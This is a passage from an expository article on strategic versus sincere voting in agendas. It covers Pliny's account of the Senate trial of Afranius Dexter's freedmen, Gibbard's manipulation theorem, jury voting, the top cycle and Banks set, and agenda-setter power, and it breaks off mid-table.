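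In a group this large, a bloc of voters may have reason to regret their votes even when no single voter does. Under the amendment agenda *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, sincere voters choose *a* over *b*, *d* over *a*, and *d* over *c*. No single voter could have brought about a result they preferred by voting differently. But if the four voters who rank *a* first had all voted for *b* on the first ballot, *b* would have defeated *a* by 10 to 9. It would then have defeated *d* and *c* by the same margin, giving these four voters a result they prefer to *d*.

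If the order is *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* instead, sincere voting again elects *d*, but one of the four voters could change the result alone by voting for *c*, their last choice, against *a* in the first ballot. Then *c* would beat *a* by 10 to 9, and *b* would defeat *c* and *d* in turn.

A chair who knows the voters' preferences and expects sincere votes will not always do best by putting a favourite last. Niemi and Gretlein point out that when there is no Condorcet winner, the chair should choose a particular order, which may end with another alternative. For example, one chair from Miller's group of nine has a favourite, *c*, that loses from any position, so the best the chair can do is to put *d*, the second choice, after *a* and *b*. Niemi and Gretlein also found that a chair who doesn't know what the majority prefers should take the alternatives in reverse order of the chair's own ranking,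 with the worst first. For the same chair, that order is *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*, which also leads to *d*.

In legislatures that vote on the status quo last, sincere voting therefore favours existing law over the bills that might replace it.

The order of the agenda can still matter when all voters are sophisticated, but the bias reverses. Miller notes that an early place then helps an alternative, and that cycles magnify the effect of order under both sincere and sophisticated voting.

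### The trial of Afranius Dexter's freedmen

The best-known historical example is a trial in the Roman Senate. Afranius Dexter, a consul, died violently in June 105 CE. Nobody knew whether he had killed himself, been murdered by members of his household, or ordered them to kill him. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). The senator Pliny the Younger described the debate in a letter to the jurist Titius Aristo (Letters 8.14). The website Roman Letters has the Latin text and J. B. Firth's English translation.

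Pliny wanted to release the freedmen after questioning them, another senator wanted to banish them to an island, and a third wanted to execute them. Senators voted by moving to the part of the chamber where a proposal's supporters sat. The supporters of banishment and execution were sitting together, which would have let them jointly defeat acquittal and then settle their disagreement.

Pliny anticipates a defence of this two-stage plan and compares it to the games, where a gladiator may sit out a round and then fight the winner. He answers that the proposals would not have equal chances, because once one is approved the rest fall. He demanded a separate count for each of the three. He admits that he had made the proposal that stood to gain, but says this has no bearing on the matter.

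He got the separate counts. The senator who had proposed execution then dropped his proposal and joined the supporters of banishment, and his followers went with him.

Pliny gives no numbers, but Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, illustrates the situation with 45 per cent for acquittal, 25 for banishment and 30 for execution. If preferences were also single-peaked with banishment in the middle, which McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, considers a reasonable assumption, then supporters of acquittal preferred banishment to execution, and supporters of execution preferred banishment to acquittal. Under these assumptions, the possible procedures work out as follows.

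| Procedure | How senators vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquittal against both punishments, then banishment against execution | Sincerely | Acquittal fails 45–55, then banishment wins 70–30 |
| Three separate counts | Sincerely | Acquittal wins with 45, against 30 for execution and 25 for banishment |
| Three separate counts | Execution party moves to banishment | Banishment wins 55–45 |

Banishment was the Condorcet winner, as McLean notes, and would have won under the original arrangement. If the supporters of execution had voted sincerely, Pliny's change of procedure would have led to acquittal, the result they liked least. Instead, they gave up their first choice, which could not win, to secure banishment, their second, as voter 1 does in the cycle. In McLean's account, which draws on Farquharson and on the political scientist William Riker, Pliny's manoeuvre and theirs cancelled out.

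The trial used a single count among three proposals instead of an agenda of yes-or-no votes, so it is not strictly a case of sophisticated voting by agenda. Farquharson used it as a running example because he could compare the two kinds of procedure with the same voters.

On these figures, yes-or-no votes taken in a certain order could also have defeated the Condorcet winner, banishment. Suppose the Senate had voted first on whether to banish the freedmen. It could plausibly have done so, since the formula for a division sent those who agreed with a proposal to one side and those who favoured "any other course" elsewhere. Sincere supporters of acquittal and of execution would all have voted no, hoping for their own proposals, and banishment would have failed by 25 to 75. The supporters of banishment would then have decided the vote between acquittal and execution. Whichever they chose, one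 of the other two groups would have ended with its worst result after helping to vote down its second choice. If that group had looked ahead, it would have voted for banishment, which would then have passed.

### What scholars dispute about the trial

Scholars disagree about which proposal won. The historian Richard Talbert complained in 1984 that Pliny never makes clear whether acquittal or banishment prevailed. At the end of the letter, Pliny writes that three proposals became two and that *altera* of the two won. The word can mean "one of the two" or "the second". Whitton reads it as "the second" in the order Pliny listed the proposals, and concludes that banishment won. A year earlier, *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14* (Whitton 2009) had described the outcome as an acquittal.

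The answer depends partly on how many senators supported acquittal. In Firth's translation, Pliny writes that far more senators favoured it than "the other two put together". Acquittal would then have had a majority and been certain to win under any of these procedures, so the execution party's move would have been pointless. But the Latin phrase is *in duabus singulis*, and *singulis* means "taken singly". The Historian's Hut's *The Suspicious Death of Consul Afranius Dexter and the Chaotic Trial* (2025) quotes a translation that follows this sense, in which more senators favoured acquittal than "either of the other two proposals".

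The rest of the letter fits this version better. Pliny replies to critics who feared that separate counts might let acquittal win, an objection nobody would have raised if acquittal already had a majority. If the other two groups together outnumbered the acquitters, and the whole execution party switched to banishment, banishment must have won.

The motives for the switch are less certain. Pliny writes that the leader of the execution group either was persuaded by the fairness of Pliny's demand or feared that acquittal would win, and he presents the second explanation as his own guess. He also writes that the leader's authority had drawn the followers, who abandoned the proposal when he did. So perhaps only the leader calculated, and the others followed him.

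Budziszewski (1986), in *Persuading Caesar*, questions whether the trial was a voting game and suggests it was closer to an advising game, in which policymakers vote mainly to advise others who will act later. The calculations in the table assume that senators cared only about which proposal won. A senator who voted to send someone else a message might have had good reason to sit with a proposal that was sure to lose.

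Pliny may also have understood less of the theory than modern writers find in his letter. Vasić (2023), in *Did Pliny the Younger Attempt to Rig the Vote*, suggests that he was probably the first person to come upon the idea of single-peaked preferences. Pliny does place banishment between the other two sentences, and says it is somewhat closer to acquittal because both leave the accused alive. But he is comparing the sentences themselves, to argue that all three should stand alone, and doesn't discuss how each group of senators would rank the two proposals it opposed. Vasić also has Pliny presiding over the meeting. In the letter, however, he presses his demand amid interruptions, and the consul directs senators to their places during a division. Pliny seems to have been a participant who persuaded the chamber to change its procedure.

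### The early history of the idea

Later writers on elections repeatedly found that voters could gain by misreporting their preferences. In 1770 Jean-Charles de Borda, a French military engineer, proposed that voters rank all the candidates and that each candidate receive points according to rank. Borda remarked that the method was "only for honest men". The Institut de France adopted it in 1796 for electing members and gave it up in 1800. Daunou, one of its officers, recorded that voters had learned to rank their favourite's most dangerous rivals at the bottom.

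Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, had a similar experience in the 1870s. According to McLean, he recommended Borda's method for college decisions, then abandoned it when he found how easily colleagues could manipulate it. Dodgson also named majority cycles.

The Danish lawyer Albert Heckscher had written a dissertation that dealt with cycles, strategic voting and the influence of voting order by 1892, half a century before Black took up the same problems (Lagerspetz 2014, *Albert Heckscher on collective decision-making*).

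## How many alternatives and voters does it take for sincere voting to fail?

Every failure described so far involved at least three voters and three alternatives. Sincere voting can also fail with two voters, but it never fails with only two alternatives, as long as voters know which one they prefer. The table shows when a voter under an amendment agenda can have reason to regret voting sincerely.

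| Number of voters | Two alternatives | Three or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| One | Never | Never |
| Two, or any larger even number | Never | Sometimes, depending on the tie-breaking rule |
| Three, or any larger odd number | Never | Sometimes, even without a tie |

### Two alternatives

With two alternatives there is only one vote, and voting sincerely, for the alternative one prefers, is never a mistake. To see why, consider a voter who prefers *a* to *b* and the ways the others might vote. Osborne sets out the possible cases in a table like this one, which includes the option of abstaining.

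| Lead of *a* among the other voters | Result if the voter supports *a* | Result if the voter abstains | Result if the voter supports *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| 1 | *a* | *a* | tie |
| 0 | *a* | tie | *b* |
| −1 | tie | *b* | *b* |
| −2 or less | *b* | *b* | *b* |

In every row, the result stays the same or gets worse for this voter from left to right. A tie counts as something between *a* and *b*, since a coin toss gives the voter an even chance of each and a fixed rule picks one or the other. Supporting *a* is therefore at least as good as the other two choices whatever everyone else does, and in the middle rows it is better.

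The argument assumes only that an extra vote for *a* never turns a win for *a* into a loss, which is also true when *a* needs a two-thirds majority. A group of voters cannot gain by voting insincerely together either, because those who would prefer the other result are already voting for it. If voting takes time or money, a voter may do best to abstain, but never to vote for the alternative they like less.

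### One voter

When there is only one voter, sincere voting always produces that voter's favourite, however many alternatives there are and whatever the agenda. The favourite is the result at one or more end points of the voting tree, so at least one side of the first vote can still lead to it. A sincere voter chooses the side with the best possible result, which must be a side that can lead to the favourite. The same holds at each later vote until only the favourite remains.

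The argument also works for a larger group if more than half its members have the same favourite. Together they win every ballot, so nobody outside the majority can change the result.

### Two voters

Suppose voter 1 ranks the alternatives *a b c* and voter 2 ranks them *b c a*. They vote by amendment agenda, first between *a* and *b* and then between the winner and *c*. Ties go to *c* over *a* and to *a* over *b*. Voter 2 votes sincerely, and voter 1 can vote for either *a* or *b* on the first ballot.

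| | Voter 1 first votes for *a* (sincere) | Voter 1 first votes for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First ballot | 1–1, and the tie goes to *a* | *b* wins 2–0 |
| Second ballot | *a* against *c* is 1–1, and the tie goes to *c* | *b* beats *c* 2–0 |
| Result for voter 1 | *c*, the last choice | *b*, the second choice |

This tie-breaking rule is plausible because many assemblies treat a tied motion as lost. If *a* is a bill, *b* the amended bill and *c* the status quo, a tied vote on the amendment leaves the original bill, and a tied vote on the bill leaves the status quo.

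The tie-breaking rule also has the same effect as a third vote, because it decides only when the two voters disagree. Its order of priority, *c a b*, is voter 3's ranking in the committee with the majority cycle, so the example is that committee with the rule in place of voter 3.

Of the six possible tie-breaking orders, only *c a b* makes sincere voting fail for these two voters. If *b* has priority over *a*, then *b* wins the first ballot and defeats *c*. If *a* has priority over both of the others, it wins both ties and voter 1 gets their first choice.

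Under each of the other orders, sincere voting fails for some other pair of rankings. Suppose the first ballot is between *a* and *b*, the winner faces *c*, and ties go to the alternative that comes first alphabetically. One voter ranks the alternatives *c b a*, and the other ranks them *b c a*. If both vote sincerely, *b* beats *a* and then wins a tie with *c*. If the first voter instead votes for *a*, their last choice, in the first ballot, *a* wins a tie with *b*. Both voters then choose *c* over *a*, so the first voter gets their favourite.

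If a coin decides ties, voter 1's best first vote in the original example depends on how much they like each alternative. A sincere first vote leads to *a* with probability 1/4, *b* with probability 1/2, and *c* with probability 1/4, while voting for *b* instead guarantees *b*. Voter 1 should therefore vote sincerely only if they value *b* less than the average of *a* and *c*.

When the number of voters is even and nobody abstains, this kind of regret always involves a tie. Switching sides changes the margin by two votes, so one voter's switch can affect a ballot only by making or breaking a tie. With an odd number of voters, a single switch can turn a one-vote win into a one-vote loss, as it does for voter 1 in the three-member cycle.

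Sincere voting can also fail in larger groups. If two voters with opposite rankings, such as *a b c* and *c b a*, join the three-member committee, their sincere votes cancel out in every ballot of an amendment agenda, so voter 1 can still change the first result alone. Adding more such pairs extends the example to every larger odd number of voters, and adding pairs to the two-voter example extends it to every larger even number. Adding alternatives that everyone ranks last doesn't prevent the failure either, because they lose every ballot against the original three.

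### Gibbard's theorem

In 1961, Farquharson and the philosopher Michael Dummett conjectured that no voting procedure could remove the problem, and they proved a similar result for a limited class of procedures. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this for all procedures that do not involve chance in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a version of the theorem in 1975.

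The theorem uses four definitions.

- A **game form** is any procedure in which each player chooses a strategy and the strategies together determine one result. It includes the rules but not the players' preferences.
- A strategy is **dominant** for a player with a given ranking if, whatever the others do, no other strategy would give that player a better result.
- A game form is **straightforward** if every player has a dominant strategy for every ranking they might have.
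- A **dictator** is a player who can bring about any of the possible results, whatever the others do.

Gibbard's theorem is that if a procedure has at least three possible results and no dictator, some voter with some ranking of those results has no strategy that is best regardless of how the others act.

Sincere voting can fail in every case except the theorem's two exceptions. With two alternatives, there are too few possible results for the theorem to apply, and with one voter, that voter is a dictator. Any other agenda decided by majority vote has at least three possible results and no dictator. In the three-member cycle, for example, voter 1 still has two plans after the first round of elimination, because which one is better depends on what the others do.

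The theorem also holds for any definition of a sincere vote. Vlek (2009) points out in *Allan Gibbard* that a game form does not specify which strategy is honest. An agenda doesn't either. No rule that turns a voter's own ranking into votes, including the hopeful and cautious readings of a sincere vote, makes the votes safe for every voter in every situation.

Osborne uses Arrow's impossibility theorem to prove the result for procedures in which voters report rankings. Suppose a procedure picks any alternative that everyone ranks first, and no voter can gain from a false report. If one voter moves *y* up in their ranking, the outcome must either stay the same or change to *y*. Suppose it changed from *x* to a third alternative, *w*. The voter's old and new rankings place *x* and *w* in the same order, so a voter with one of these rankings would gain by reporting the other.

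The next step is to construct a ranking for the group. It places *x* above *y* if the procedure picks *x* when both are moved to the top of every voter's ranking, with each voter's order of the two unchanged. Osborne shows that these comparisons never form a cycle and agree with any unanimous preference. The comparison between *x* and *y* also depends only on how each voter ranks those two. By Arrow's theorem, when there are at least three alternatives, a group ranking with these properties must copy the ranking of one voter, who is therefore a dictator. Majority preferences avoid a dictator but can form a cycle.

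The result also holds for procedures that use votes or other actions instead of reported rankings. Suppose such a procedure gave every voter a dominant strategy for each ranking they might have. A clerk could then ask the voters for their rankings and play each voter's dominant strategy. Nobody would gain by giving the clerk a false ranking, so the clerk's procedure would need a dictator, and so would the original one.

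The theorem establishes only that, among all possible combinations of rankings, there is at least one in which a voter can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. It does not show how often such combinations occur, and if some rankings cannot occur, sincere voting may be safe. Vlek also lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons a voter might not exploit an opportunity.

Using chance makes a few more procedures strategy-proof, but they are not attractive. Gibbard (1977), *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, treats the rules for breaking ties as part of the procedure, so a vote that may end in a coin toss has lotteries as its possible results. Gibbard proved that a procedure based on ranked ballots can be strategy-proof only if it is a random mixture of two kinds of rule. Under one kind, a single voter's ballot determines the result, and under the other, only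 two fixed alternatives can win. For example, a group could draw one ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice, or draw two alternatives and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard (1978), *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extends the result to procedures in which voters choose strategies instead of submitting rankings, as they do in an agenda.

### Two alternatives and private evidence

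So far each voter has known which alternative they prefer. Jurors all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but each has only their own impression of the evidence to judge which verdict does that. Condorcet argued in 1785 that a majority of such people is more likely to be right than any one of them. Most proofs of his jury theorem assume that each person votes for the alternative that looks better on their own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that such voting need not be an equilibrium, even when everyone has the same aim and there are only two alternatives.

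*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) shows why with an example. A group must accept or reject strict measures against a virus, and everyone wants to accept if the risk is high and reject if it is low. Each member privately receives a "high" or "low" signal. The signal is "high" with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low.

Suppose there are three voters and the two levels of risk are initially equally likely. A voter with a "high" signal who considers only that signal puts the probability of high risk at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 per cent, and votes to accept. But this vote matters only if the other two disagree. If they follow their signals, they disagree with probability 0.18 when the risk is high and 0.48 when it is low, so their disagreement is evidence of low risk. This evidence lowers the probability of high risk to about 46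 per cent, and the voter should reject.

If all three follow their signals, they decide correctly 81 per cent of the time. If one of them always votes to reject, this rises to 82.5 per cent, and the other two still do best by following their signals. Simple majority rule makes acceptance too easy when "high" signals are so common. If acceptance required all three votes, everyone could safely follow their signals, and the group would be right about 83 per cent of the time.

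The failure of sincere voting in juries doesn't contradict the proof for two alternatives, because "sincere" means something different there. In an agenda, sincere voters ignore later votes. A jury has no later votes, and a sincere juror votes as if deciding alone, mistakenly ignoring what the other votes would reveal about the facts. The proof for two alternatives assumes that a voter prefers *a* however the others vote, but learning that the others are evenly split can change which alternative a juror prefers.

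Han and colleagues also distinguish sincere voting from informative voting, in which people vote as their signal indicates. The two coincide in the example. But if the prior probability of high risk were only one in ten, a "high" signal would raise it to just 20 per cent, so a sincere voter would reject while an informative voter would accept.

In large groups, voting on one's own signal can work well or very badly. With the signals in the three-voter example, about 90 per cent would vote to accept when the risk is high and about 40 per cent when it is low, so a large majority vote would almost always be right. If the signal were "high" with probability 0.8 under high risk and 0.6 under low risk, most voters would support acceptance either way, and the group would almost always be wrong when the risk is low.

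Han and colleagues find that strategic voters do better. As the group grows, they almost always reach the decision the majority would make if it knew the facts, in any equilibrium where no set of voters can gain much by deviating together.

Strategic voting does not make every rule reliable, however. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, show that a strategic jury reaches the verdict its pivotal member would choose knowing that their vote is decisive. Large juries reach the right verdict under mild conditions if conviction requires a fixed share of the votes below 100%, but if it requires unanimity, they reliably do so only if a juror's evidence of innocence can be arbitrarily strong.

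## Which alternative wins when everyone looks ahead?

When voters know one another's preferences and all look ahead, the result depends only on the agenda and on which alternatives beat which. If one alternative beats every other, it wins under any agenda. If none does, the winner can change with the agenda, but only within limits.

### A Condorcet winner wins under every agenda

Suppose *c* beats every other alternative. Every alternative is the result at some end point of the voting tree, so the proof can start at an end point where *c* wins and work back up.

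1. At the vote just before this end point, one side leads to *c*. The other side also leads to a single result, once the later votes are worked out. Either that result is *c* too, or *c* beats it, so the majority chooses *c*.
2. At the vote before that, one side again leads to *c*, and the same reasoning applies.
3. The step repeats at every earlier vote, up to the first.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the agenda tree. Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, gave an example in which voters who look ahead choose the Condorcet winner and sincere voters don't. McKelvey and Niemi covered agendas in general. Given the figures used for the trial of Dexter's freedmen, senators who looked ahead would have chosen banishment under any agenda.

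### The top cycle

When there is no Condorcet winner, the winning alternative must still beat each of the others, directly or indirectly. One alternative beats another indirectly if it beats a third that beats the other, or if a longer chain of such wins connects them. The top cycle is the set of alternatives that beat all the others directly or indirectly.

Each member of the top cycle directly beats everything outside it. If an outsider beat a member, it would beat everything else at least indirectly, through that member, and so would belong to the top cycle.

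The winner is always in the top cycle, a result Osborne credits to McKelvey and Niemi. At least one end point of the tree is an alternative from the top cycle. At each vote on the way back up, the majority either keeps the current result or switches to an alternative that beats it, and only another alternative in the top cycle can beat one that is already there.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. Otherwise the top cycle has at least three members. In Miller's group of nineteen voters, the top cycle consists of *a*, *b* and *d*. More voters rank *c* first than any other alternative, but no agenda can make it win if everyone looks ahead.

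Miller proved in the same 1977 article that every member of the top cycle can win under some successive agenda. The proof uses the fact that all the members can be arranged in one circle, each beating the next.

To see why, take the largest circle that can be formed from members and suppose it leaves some out. A left-out member that beat part of the circle and lost to part of it would fit between two neighbours and make the circle larger, so each left-out member either beats the whole circle or loses to all of it. Since chains of victories connect all members in both directions, some left-out member *l* that loses to the circle must beat some left-out member *u* that beats the circle. Then *l* and *u* can be inserted between two neighbours, because a circle member beats *l*, *l* beats *u*, and *u* beats the next circle member, so the original circle was not the largest.

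The person who sets the agenda can make a chosen member win by putting it first, then the other members in order round the circle, so that each beats the next, and then the outsiders. If every member failed, an outsider would win. The last member beats any outsider, so voters would accept it if the vote got that far. They would therefore accept the member before it, which beats it, and so on back to the first.

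### A winner that everyone likes less

Some members of the top cycle are poor choices because every voter prefers the same other alternative. Voters with the rankings below adopted *z* when they voted sincerely under an amendment agenda, although all three prefer *w*. Voters who look ahead can reach the same result under a successive agenda.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *w* | *x* | *y* |
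| Second | *z* | *w* | *x* |
| Third | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Worst | *x* | *y* | *z* |

Here *z* beats *y*, *y* beats *x*, *x* beats *w*, and *w* beats *z*, so all four alternatives are in the top cycle. Following these wins from *z* gives the order *z*, *y*, *x*, *w*.

| Ballot | Yes leads to | No leads to | Votes for yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt *z*? | *z* | *y* | Voters 1 and 2 |
| Adopt *y*? | *y* | *x* | Voters 1 and 3 |
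| Adopt *x*? | *x* | *w* | Voters 2 and 3 |

The committee adopts *z* on the first ballot, and *w* never comes up. Voter 1 ranks *w* first but votes for *z*, because rejecting it would lead to *y*. All three voters would gain if they agreed to vote down *z*, *y* and *x* in turn, leaving *w*. But voters 2 and 3 would break the agreement in the ballot on *x*, because they both prefer *x* to *w*.

Osborne describes a family of three-voter examples, taken from Moulin, in which the pattern extends to any number of alternatives. With 100 alternatives, all of them are in the top cycle, even though all three voters prefer one particular alternative to the same 97 others.

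### Amendment agendas and the Banks set

No amendment agenda leads to *z* if these voters look ahead. One way to see this is through the uncovered set, which Miller and the mathematician Peter Fishburn proposed independently in the 1970s. One alternative covers another if it beats the other and everything the other beats. The uncovered set contains the alternatives that nothing covers. In the example, *w* covers *z* because *w* beats *z* and *y*, the only alternative that *z* beats.

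An equivalent test is whether an alternative can reach every other in at most two steps, by beating it or by beating something that beats it. *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks, 1985) gives a way to calculate this. It uses a table with a one wherever the row's alternative beats the column's, and a zero everywhere else. Adding this table to its matrix square gives the number of one-step and two-step routes from each row's alternative to each column's.

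| From | to *w* | to *x* | to *y* | to *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *x* | 1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| *y* | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| *z* | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

The zero in the last row shows that *z* cannot reach *w*, so *z* is covered.

Miller showed in 1980 that only uncovered alternatives can win under an amendment agenda, and Banks later found exactly which ones can. A chain is a list in which each alternative beats all those after it, and it is complete if no alternative outside it beats every member. The alternatives that can win are those at the head of at least one complete chain, and they make up the Banks set.

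Shepsle and Weingast's rule produces a list, called the sophisticated sequence, whose first entry is the winner. In an amendment agenda, an alternative gets its own place in the list only if it beats every entry already there. Without repeats, the entries therefore form a chain in which each beats all those added before it. Every alternative left out loses to at least one entry, so none can be added above the winner.

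Conversely, any head of a complete chain can win. The setter puts all the other alternatives first, in any order, and then the chain, starting with its head. Every member of the chain gets a place in the list, and no other alternative does, because each one loses to some member of the chain.

| Winner | Complete chain | Amendment order that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | *w*, *z*, *y* | *x*, *w*, *z*, *y* |
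| *x* | *x*, *w*, *z* | *y*, *x*, *w*, *z* |
| *y* | *y*, *x* | *w*, *z*, *y*, *x* |

The only chain with *z* at its head and anything below it is *z*, *y*. It is incomplete because *w* beats both.

The same argument rules out an alternative *a* when every voter prefers the same alternative *b* to it. Then *b* beats *a*, and it also beats everything *a* beats, because each voter in a majority that prefers *a* to a third alternative also prefers *b* to that alternative. So *b* beats every member of any chain headed by *a*, and no such chain is complete.

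Working through all 24 possible orders for the three voters shows how the two agendas differ.

| Winner | Successive orders | Amendment orders |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | 6 | 6 |
| *x* | 10 | 12 |
| *y* | 6 | 6 |
| *z* | 2 | 0 |

The bad result is rare even under successive agendas. It needs *z* first and *y* second.

Here the Banks set is the same as the uncovered set, but in other cases it can be smaller. Banks gives an example with nine alternatives, of which seven are enough to explain the difference. One alternative, *e*, beats *f*, *g* and *h*, which form a cycle. Three rivals beat *e*, and each of them loses to a different one of *f*, *g* and *h* and beats the other two. *e* is uncovered because it can reach every rival in two steps. But it would need *f*, *g* and *h* all in its chain to stop every rival from beating everything in the chain. A chain can't contain a cycle, so it has to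 omit one of the three. The rival that loses only to that one then beats everything in the chain, which keeps *e* out of the Banks set. If one majority among *f*, *g* and *h* were reversed, there would be no cycle and *e* could win.

The uncovered set can be calculated with a matrix, but Banks knew of no comparably simple way to calculate the Banks set. The Banks set also matters when no chair imposes the agenda, since Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton arrive at it for amendment voting when the agenda arises in equilibrium from voters' proposals.

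### Why an early place helps

In both standard agendas, moving an alternative later never hurts it under sincere voting, and moving it earlier never hurts it when everyone looks ahead.

Suppose *x* wins, and the chair moves it one place forward, ahead of *y*. Since *x* won from its old place, it beats every later entry in the sophisticated sequence other than *x* itself. (In a successive agenda, it only has to beat the next entry.) The only new alternative that could stop *x* from winning is *y*, which now comes after it.

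- If *y* does not get its own place in the list, *x* faces the same entries as before and still beats them.
- If *y* does get a place, it must beat the entries that previously came after *x*. Yet it failed to get a place when it stood in front of *x*, and only *x* can have stopped it. So *x* beats *y* and gets its place as well.

Alternatives earlier in the order could not displace *x* before, and they can't now.

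The last alternative wins only if it is a Condorcet winner. It is always the last entry in the list, so it can also be the first only if it is the sole entry, which requires it to beat every other alternative. When a legislature votes on the status quo last, existing law therefore loses the advantage it has under sincere voting and survives only if it beats every proposal on the agenda.

Under the standard agendas, a winner also still wins if a voter moves it up in their ranking. This can fail under other agendas, as Osborne shows with another example from Moulin. Three voters rank four alternatives *b a c d*, *c d b a* and *d a c b*. They first vote on whether to take the alternatives in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* or in reverse, and then follow a successive agenda in the chosen order. The forward order leads to *a* and the reverse order leads to *c*. A majority prefers *a* to *c*, so *a*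 wins.

If voter 1 now ranks *a* above *b*, the forward order still leads to *a*, but the reverse order leads to *d*. Voters 2 and 3 prefer *d* to *a*, so they choose the reverse order. Moving the original winner, *a*, up in voter 1's ranking therefore leads to *d*, voter 1's last choice.

### What an agenda setter can obtain

An agenda setter who knows the majority's preferences can obtain any alternative that wins under at least one permitted agenda. The next table applies this to the three voters above, with *z* as the status quo in the last two rows.

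| What the setter may choose | Alternatives that can win | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Any agenda | Top cycle | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Any successive order | Top cycle | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Any amendment order | Banks set | *w*, *x*, *y* |
| An amendment agenda that starts with the status quo; other alternatives may be left out | Everything the status quo does not cover | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
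| An amendment agenda that ends with the status quo; nothing may be left out | Heads of complete chains that end with the status quo | *x* |

When each vote decides whether to keep the current policy or replace it with a new proposal, the agenda starts with the status quo. If an alternative beats the status quo, the agenda setter can then obtain it by proposing it alone. The setter can also obtain an alternative that loses to the status quo, if it beats a third alternative that beats the status quo.

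In the committee with the majority cycle, the original bill (*a*) would lose a straight vote against the status quo (*c*). The setter can still get it passed with the order *c*, *a*, *b*, which puts the amended bill (*b*) last. The winner of the first ballot, between *c* and *a*, then faces *b*, which would beat *c* but lose to *a*. The first ballot is therefore in effect a choice between *a* and *b*, and *a* wins. Voter 3, whose favourite is the status quo, votes against it to avoid the amended bill.

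Osborne takes this result from Shepsle and Weingast and shows that the setter can't do better. Suppose the status quo covers *x*. If *x* won, it would beat every other entry in the sophisticated sequence. The status quo beats *x* and everything that *x* beats, so it would beat every other entry, take first place in the sequence and win instead.

An amendment agenda that ends with the status quo gives the setter much less power. The status quo is then always in the sophisticated sequence, so any other winner has to beat it. With *c* last, the same committee chooses *b*, whichever of *a* and *b* comes first. In the example with four alternatives, all six orders that end with *z* lead to *x*. A setter who wanted *w* would have to keep *x* off the agenda.

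The form of the tree can matter as much as the order. Trick found in *Small Binary Voting Trees* that there are only three basic kinds of tree for three alternatives, not counting relabelings and larger trees with the same effect. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, these trees give the following results.

| Kind of tree | Winner in a cycle |
|---|---|
| Successive agenda with *a* first | *a* |
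| Amendment agenda with *a* last | Whichever of *b* and *c* loses to the other |
| A tree with *a* at one end point and *b* and *c* at two each | Whichever of *b* and *c* beats the other |

Osborne's irregular tree, in which members first vote on whether to drop *a*, belongs to the last kind. Under the second and third trees, *a* can win only if it is a Condorcet winner, even though those trees may look neutral.

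Such trees affect how much looking ahead protects voters. Earlier theory held that strategic voting greatly reduces a setter's power, but it considered only amendment agendas. Ordeshook and Schwartz argued in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that agendas have more influence when the theory also covers the other kinds parliaments use.

A setter who doesn't know which alternative beats which can't use these constructions directly. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a chair in this position whose committee must rank all the alternatives by voting on pairs. The chair can fill the top place with an amendment vote that takes up the alternatives from the chair's least preferred to most preferred, then repeat this for each lower place. Even a chair who knew the majority's preferences could not reach a ranking unambiguously closer to their own. The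 proof assumes that a majority votes the same way on a pair whenever it comes up, which suits sincere voters better than those who look ahead.

### Majorities other than one half

Some groups require two thirds of the vote to pass a proposal, while others let a minority pass one. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) extended the theory to every such quota. In its main model, the earlier alternative needs a fixed number of votes to win a ballot. If it falls short, the later one advances, as a status quo would.

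Under both standard agendas, the order of voting makes no difference exactly when one alternative can reach the quota against each of the others and none of them can reach it against that alternative. A low quota makes it easier for an alternative to defeat the others but also easier for them to defeat it, and a high quota makes both harder. Simple majority is the best compromise, since any group that meets the condition under some other quota also meets it under simple majority.

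When the order matters, however, a different quota can leave the setter less choice. Barberà and Gerber give an example with five voters. Two rank the alternatives *z y x*, two rank them *y x z*, and one ranks them *x z y*. Under simple majority, *y* beats *x* by 4 to 1, *z* beats *y* by 3 to 2, and *x* beats *z* by 3 to 2, so a setter can make any of the three win. If a proposal needs four votes, only the majority for *y* over *x* is large enough, and *x* can't win in any order. If it needs all five, no alternative can defeat another and whichever comes last wins, so the setter can again make any of them win.

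The advantage of an early place also depends on simple majority. When four of the five votes are needed, *z* wins only from last place, where it is the default. In another of Barberà and Gerber's examples, with a quota below one half, an alternative wins from last place, loses when moved up to the middle, and wins again when moved to the front.

At every quota, any alternative that can win under an amendment agenda can also win under a successive one, and an amendment agenda never produces a winner that everyone likes less than some other alternative. A successive agenda can produce such a winner at any quota short of unanimity, and even at unanimity if the earlier alternative is the default instead of the later one.

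### Does strategic voting raise average welfare?

Majority preferences show how many voters prefer one alternative to another but not how strongly. To compare average welfare, *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (Lehtinen 2007) simulates voters who each have a utility for every alternative, a number for how much they like it. The voters are unsure of one another's preferences. Strategic voters choose the side with the higher expected utility, based on how likely they think each alternative is to win the last ballot.

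A small example shows why this can help. Three voters first choose between *x* and *y*, and the winner faces *z*.

| Utility of | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C |
|---|---|---|---|
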